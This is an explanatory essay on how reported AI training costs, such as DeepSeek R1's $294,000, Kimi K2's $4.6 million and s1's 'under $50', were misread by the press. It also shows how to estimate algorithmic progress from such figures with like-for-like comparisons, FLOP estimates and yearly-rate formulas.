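In September 2025 DeepSeek published a training cost of $294,000 for R1, lower than the figure reported in January, and no comparable market fall followed. This suggests that a low training cost alone was not enough to frighten investors. The press coverage, however, repeated the mistakes of January.

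Reuters, in a report carried by CTV News, compared the $294,000 with Altman's "much more" than $100 million and didn't mention V3's cost. It described training costs as the expense of running powerful chips for weeks or months to process vast amounts of text and code. This describes pre-training well, but the $294,000 excludes pre-training. Using $100 million for OpenAI, DeepSeek's cost was 340 times lower. Including V3's final run lowers the ratio to about 17, though it's still unclear what Altman's figure covers.

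The article's own details should have raised doubts. Reuters reported that R1 had trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, but that run accounts for only $82,000 of the total. Most of the rest paid for R1-Zero.

Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* presented the $294,000 as the full training cost. heise described the figure as "once again significantly lower than previous estimates", as though DeepSeek had revised the $5.6 million downwards. The summary of the Scientific American article said DeepSeek had made its "market-shaking" model for $300,000, but the article itself explained that this was in addition to about $6 million for the base model.

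ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* also mentioned the $6 million, but called the $294,000 "paltry" and said it had "completely shot down" a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that training a model could one day cost $100 billion. Amodei was talking about much larger future models, and the $294,000 was the cost of adding reasoning to an existing one, so it has no bearing on his prediction. ITPro added that DeepSeek appeared vindicated now that R1 had passed peer review. The earlier argument about DeepSeek's honesty had returned, and a correct figure was again mistaken for the complete cost.

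The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* correctly notes that the figure excluded the much larger cost of V3. For balance, Jacobs's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* adds SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers, but that covers equipment for the whole company.

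## How can a reported training cost be used to judge algorithmic progress?

A reported training cost gives some information about algorithmic progress, but costs also fall for other reasons, and a reader has to account for those first. The cost also needs a like-for-like comparison. Fewer people would have been misled by R1's $294,000 if they had compared it with the cost of the same training stage in another model. The steps below are roughly in order of how much a mistake in each would distort the conclusion.

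1. Find out what the figure covers. It could be one stage of training, the final training run, all the compute for a project or a whole company's spending. The developer's own technical report is the best place to look.
2. Convert dollars to GPU hours with the rental price, and GPU hours to FLOP with the speed of the chips. If the developer has published the active parameters and the number of tokens, the 6-FLOP rule gives a second estimate. A large gap between the two usually means that the figure covers something else.
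3. Choose a comparator, an older model whose cost covers the same things.
4. Check that the two models perform equally well on tests that the new model's developer didn't choose.
5. Count the months between the models and convert the saving to a yearly rate.
6. Ask whether the new model learned from a stronger one. If it did, add the teacher's cost or leave the model out, as Ho and colleagues did with distilled models.

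Reasoning models have made it harder to match models by capability, because a developer can now raise a model's score by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training cost. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has a "heavy" mode that follows eight lines of reasoning at once and combines them, using eight times the usual computation, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. A fair comparison therefore gives both models about the same amount of computation per question.

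### The yearly rate

If two models are equally good, the yearly rate at which the cost fell is

(old cost ÷ new cost)^(12 ÷ months between them).

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and, according to Altman, cost more than $100 million. V3 came out 21 months later and cost $5.576 million. If GPT-4 cost $100 million, the ratio is 17.9, and the annual rate is 17.9^(12/21) ≈ 5.2. On these figures, the cost of a model like GPT-4 fell about fivefold a year, a little faster than the fourfold rate Amodei assumed for better methods and cheaper hardware together.

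The result depends heavily on the comparator:

| Comparison | Old cost ÷ new cost | Months | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's $100 million as a final run, against V3's final run | 18 | 21 | 5.2 |
| The same, after removing staff costs from GPT-4's figure | 9 to 13 | 21 | 3.5 to 4.3 |
| GPT-4's $100 million as a whole project, against $31 million to $100 million for V3 | 1 to 3.2 | 21 | 1 to 2 |
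| OpenAI's $5 billion budget in GPT-4's place, against V3's final run | 900 | 21 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B's final run, against V3's | 11 | 5 | 320 |

The staff costs in the second row come from an Epoch AI estimate, quoted by Lyons, that researchers' pay makes up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a leading model. Altman didn't define his figure, so the first three rows are all possible readings of it, and the resulting rates of progress range from fairly fast to zero.

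The budget of $5 billion produces an absurd rate because it pays for many models and much research. The Llama comparison uses the costs of two final training runs, but the models are only five months apart, so the exponent is 2.4 and the formula magnifies every flaw in the comparison. If the true ratio is half the apparent one, the yearly rate is 1.5 times too high over 21 months, but 5.3 times too high over five months. Meta used a lot of compute for the performance it got, and the formula counts that inefficiency as five months of progress. Comparing two models from the same year can show which developer is more efficient, but it is a poor basis for a yearly rate.

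Estimates based on release dates can also be wrong because developers may hold a finished model back for months. If OpenAI had finished GPT-4 six months before releasing it and DeepSeek had released V3 at once, the gap would be 27 months and the rate would fall from 5.2 to 3.6. Differences in quality can make the estimate too low. V3 performed at about the level of GPT-4o, a later and better model than GPT-4, so a model that only matched GPT-4 should have needed even less compute. If V3's extra quality was worth a factor of 2 in compute, the rate would rise from 5.2 to 7.7.

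### Which part of the saving is algorithmic

A fall in cost is the product of several changes:

old cost ÷ new cost = (price ratio) × (chip speed ratio) × (utilisation ratio) × (FLOP ratio).

Only the FLOP ratio measures algorithmic progress. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's chips, rental price or FLOP, so the table uses invented values for an older run that cost about $100 million. V3's values cover only pre-training, and its FLOP count is estimated using the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

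| | Older run (invented) | V3 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a GPU hour | $3 | $2 | 1.5 times |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 330 | 989 | 3 times |
| Utilisation of that peak | 30% | 35% | 1.17 times |
| FLOP | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 times |
| Cost | $97 million | $5.3 million | 18 times |

A 3.5-fold fall in FLOP over 21 months is about twofold a year. In this example, the cost fell fivefold a year while methods improved at less than half that rate. The rest of the fall came from chips that were faster and cheaper to rent.

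The table has no separate row for number format. V3's 8-bit arithmetic doesn't reduce the number of operations, but it appears as higher utilisation because the table uses the 16-bit peak as its baseline.

Someone worried about a sudden acceleration might still want to count a better number format as algorithmic progress, since it is an idea that spreads as software. But the gains from number formats and higher utilisation are limited. Halving the length of the numbers at most doubles a chip's speed, and developers can only do this a few times before the numbers are too coarse to train with. A run at 35% utilisation would be less than three times as fast at 100%. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how far better methods can reduce the FLOP needed for training.

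Dividing up a cost like this is rough when two companies used different data and chips. A controlled experiment is better, because one developer changes one method and keeps the rest fixed. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used a measure called compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute of a baseline model divided by that of a more efficient model with the same performance. They estimated the gain from mixture of experts at about 11 by comparing the GPU hours of Llama 3.1 405B and V3, but warned that the models differed in other ways. They thought a factor of 7 more reliable, which came from an earlier Google experiment comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a conventional one that used the same amount of arithmetic per token. In a third comparison they cite, a small DeepSeek model matched a conventional Llama model with 40% of the compute, a gain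 of 2.5.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a still narrower test. Moonshot trained small models that all used eight experts per token but differed in their total number of experts. To reach the same prediction error, a model with 384 experts needed 1.69 times less compute than one with 64, and 1.15 times less than one with 256, the number in V3. The 1.15-fold improvement is much smaller than the elevenfold one, but it is also much better established.

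### The $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of Kimi K3, in November 2025. CNBC then reported that it cost $4.6 million to train. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) described how the figure added to the model's popularity.

The $4.6 million figure has no primary source. CNBC attributed it to an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. The Decoder applied the figure to "the Kimi K2 model", the older model, released in July 2025, from which Moonshot made K2 Thinking. When asked about the figure on Reddit, Moonshot's head, Yang Zhilin, said it was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it, as reported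 by Lv (2025) in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*.

Moonshot did publish enough about K2 to test what the figure might cover. K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters, and Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the 6-FLOP rule gives

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

Training Moonshot's model took 8% less computation than training V3. At $2 an hour, $4.6 million buys 2.3 million GPU hours. Each chip would have had to average 366 trillion operations a second to finish in that time. Moonshot used H800s, so this is 37% of the chip's 16-bit peak, close to V3's 35%. That speed is plausible, although Moonshot avoided 8-bit arithmetic for fear of making the model worse, and used 8-bit numbers only to store some intermediate results.

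K2's pre-training alone would have cost about $4.6 million, which leaves almost nothing in that figure for other work. If CNBC's source meant pre-training, the figure excludes K2's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, all the further training that produced K2 Thinking, and the experiments Yang mentioned. If the source meant only the further training, K2 Thinking cost roughly twice as much in total. The second reading is possible, but the first is more likely because the figure closely matches the cost of K2's pre-training.

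On the first reading, V3 is a good comparator for K2, which took only 1.08 times less compute. But K2 was considerably better. In Moonshot's tests, it solved 65.8% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.8% for DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, K2 scored 75.1% and the V3 update scored 68.4%. Moonshot made a better model with roughly the same compute, so the cost reflects almost none of the progress.

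Including K2's lead over V3 requires estimating how much more compute V3's methods would have needed to reach K2's level. On Ho and colleagues' scale, doubling the compute adds about 0.12 to a model's capability score, so a lead of 0.24 would count as a fourfold saving in compute. Some of K2's lead also came from training stages that the $4.6 million probably excludes. The lead is largest on software tasks, and Moonshot trained K2 for these after pre-training, using a system that could run more than 10,000 test environments at once.

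These are the developer's own tests. Visitors to a site where people compare anonymous models' answers ranked K2 fifth overall in July 2025, and first among models that anyone can download. K2 Thinking did less well on an independent run of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many subjects, where it scored 22.3% without tools and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 26.5%. Lv also reported user complaints that K2 Thinking was slow and less impressive in use than its rankings suggested. K2 Thinking was a strong model, but comparing $4.6 million with the cost of GPT-5 would have meant comparing models of different ability.

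### The $534,700 for MiniMax-M1

MiniMax, the Shanghai developer whose accounts Denain and Wu studied, published its own training cost figure in June 2025. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives a rental cost of $534,700 for a reasoning model and states that this covers only reinforcement learning, on 512 H800s for three weeks. At $2 an hour, that amount pays for 267,000 GPU hours, or just under 22 days on 512 chips, which is consistent with the stated duration.

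MiniMax started from its older model MiniMax-Text-01, which has 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. Before the reinforcement learning, it trained that model on another 7.5 trillion tokens rich in mathematics, science and code. This took 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule, nearly two-thirds of the compute used for V3's entire pre-training. It would have cost about $3.3 million at the average speed of V3's chips, six times the published figure of $534,700. The published figure also excludes the fine-tuning that followed and the original training of MiniMax-Text-01.

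The right comparison is with R1's $294,000, which also covers only the training added to an existing model. MiniMax spent 1.8 times as much, but it reported that its model was better overall than the original R1, so the higher cost isn't evidence that its methods were worse. DeepSeek didn't publish the $294,000 figure until September. In June, the best available figure for R1 was Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million, which was too high and made MiniMax seem to have roughly halved the cost.

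MiniMax's paper contains better evidence of algorithmic progress than the training cost it reports. MiniMax found that the usual way of stabilising reinforcement learning discards the largest adjustments, which often concern rare words such as "however" and "wait" at which a model reconsiders its reasoning. Its new method keeps these adjustments but limits their size. In a test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, it matched the 2024 AIME score of DAPO, a competing method, in half the training steps. Both methods were tested with the same model and training questions, but the gain applies only to the reinforcement learning stage.

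### The "under $50" reasoning model

In February 2025, researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and Ai2 introduced the reasoning model s1. Silicon UK's *Researchers Deliver High-Performance AI Model For Under $50* reported that it outperformed o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1, on certain tasks. That article's title puts the cost at under $50, while Willison's *S1* puts the cost of the same training run at $6.

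The primary source, *s1* (2025), reports that training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is 6.9 GPU hours, or $14 at $2 an hour. The reported costs of $50 and $6 would require hourly rents of $7.21 and $0.87 per GPU. These costs differ by a factor of 8 for the same computation, which is a good reason to compare GPU hours or FLOP whenever a developer publishes them.

The 6.9 GPU hours covered only the fine-tuning of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples. Pre-training that model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the token count in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). At V3's chip speed and $2 per GPU hour, this would cost about $5.6 million, coincidentally the same as DeepSeek's headline figure. The researchers also took the reasoning in their examples from Google's Gemini, whose cost is unknown, and selected the 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000. A comparison run on the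 whole pool took 394 GPU hours, 57 times as many as the run that made the headlines.

Comparing $50 with the cost of o1 therefore means comparing the last half-hour of work on one model with the development of another. The $50 run is most comparable to DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a Qwen model of the same size, which took perhaps 1,300 to 2,000 GPU hours. Both were fine-tuning runs that relied on a stronger teacher model.

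Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, may become cheaper still. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it had changed the preferred token at only about 1% to 4% of positions. The new token was almost always among the original model's five most likely choices. They then built a method that adjusts the model only where its predictions are uncertain. On mathematics tests, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning after minutes of training on a single chip, at about a thousandth of the cost.

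A thousandfold saving sounds like an explosion in progress, but its effect depends on how much of the total cost the stage accounts for. If a stage makes up a share p of the cost and becomes s times cheaper, the whole model becomes

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

times cheaper. R1's extra training was 5% of the combined cost of V3 and R1. Making it a thousand times cheaper would have reduced the total by a factor of only 1.05. If reinforcement learning made up half the cost, the same improvement would nearly halve the total. The saving would matter more for recent models, whose developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, provided that the method works beyond mathematics and on much larger models.

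### Why one cheap model cannot show acceleration

Comparing the training costs of two models gives only the average rate of progress between them. Detecting acceleration, a change in that rate, requires at least three models. The fivefold yearly fall in cost from GPT-4 to V3 would be the same whether costs fell steadily over the 21 months between them or hardly moved until the last three months.

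The models that people hear about are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose costs scatter around a trend, so that about two-thirds of models cost between half and twice what the trend predicts. Among 20 such models, the cheapest will on average cost about 3.6 times less than predicted, even if the trend hasn't changed. Journalists will write about that one, and readers who don't see the other 19 will think the trend has changed.

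Models from several developers falling well below the trend would be much better evidence than a single model. If methods had been cutting the compute needed threefold a year and the rate then rose to sixfold, the typical model a year later would need half as much compute as the old trend predicts. With the scatter above, a single model at half the predicted level would not be unusual. But the average of 16 models scatters by a factor of only about 1.2 instead of 2, so an average at half the predicted level would be very hard to explain by chance.

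This works only if the 16 models are reasonably independent. If developers all distilled the same stronger model, or if outsiders overestimated the training compute of the one model used for every comparison, all 16 could appear to be ahead of the trend. Anthropic attributed millions of exchanges with Claude to both Moonshot and MiniMax, so their models may also have learned from a stronger one. The models being compared would also have to match in capability on tests written after they were finished, with similar computing power per question.

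Research compute also needs to be public, because a developer can make its final run cheaper by spending more on earlier experiments. If it halves the cost of a $12 million run by adding $30 million of experiments, the final-run figure shows a twofold improvement even though the whole project has become $24 million more expensive. The improvement is still real, since other developers may benefit from the recipe. But a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research should produce more improvement per unit of research effort, and only figures for research spending could show that. Yang's answer about K2 is an honest reason to distrust the $4.6 million figure, but it doesn't provide an alternative figure.

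The strongest evidence would be an independent reproduction, in which another group trains a model with the published method and the stated amount of compute, then checks whether it reaches the same scores. A reproduction at V3's scale would cost several million dollars, and DeepSeek hasn't published its training data. Smaller tests are affordable, but a method that saves compute in a small model may save more or less in a large one. Sanderson and colleagues found that some well-known methods produced gains of up to 3.5 times in small models, while others that are supposed to help at large scale made small models worse.

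### Dismissing a real gain

The $5.6 million excluded research, but that alone does not show that DeepSeek achieved nothing unusual, as some people concluded. An omission distorts a comparison only if it affects the two sides differently. If final runs made up a tenth of each company's research and development spending, including the rest would multiply both costs by ten and leave the ratio unchanged.

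Correcting only one side of the comparison creates a new error. Replacing V3's $5.6 million with SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers, while keeping $100 million for GPT-4, makes training appear to have become 16 times as expensive in 21 months. This makes no more sense than comparing the $5.6 million with OpenAI's budget.

Kimi K2 is good evidence that V3's efficiency was real. Moonshot based K2 closely on V3, with the same 61 layers, compressed attention, and eight chosen experts per token plus one that handles every token. Moonshot trained K2 on the same type of chip with slightly less compute and got a better model. K2 wasn't an exact reproduction of V3, because Moonshot had seven more months and added improvements, including a different procedure for adjusting the parameters. The comparison also relies on Moonshot's own account of its training. Still, a second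 company found that a model of this design could reach V3's level with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be surprising if DeepSeek had hidden most of the compute behind V3.

The same applies to s1. Its reported cost of $50 is almost no guide to the cost of building a reasoning model from scratch. But the paper also showed that fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples worked about as well as using the full 59,000, and took 57 times less compute. The paper is therefore still useful as evidence of how few examples a good base model needs.
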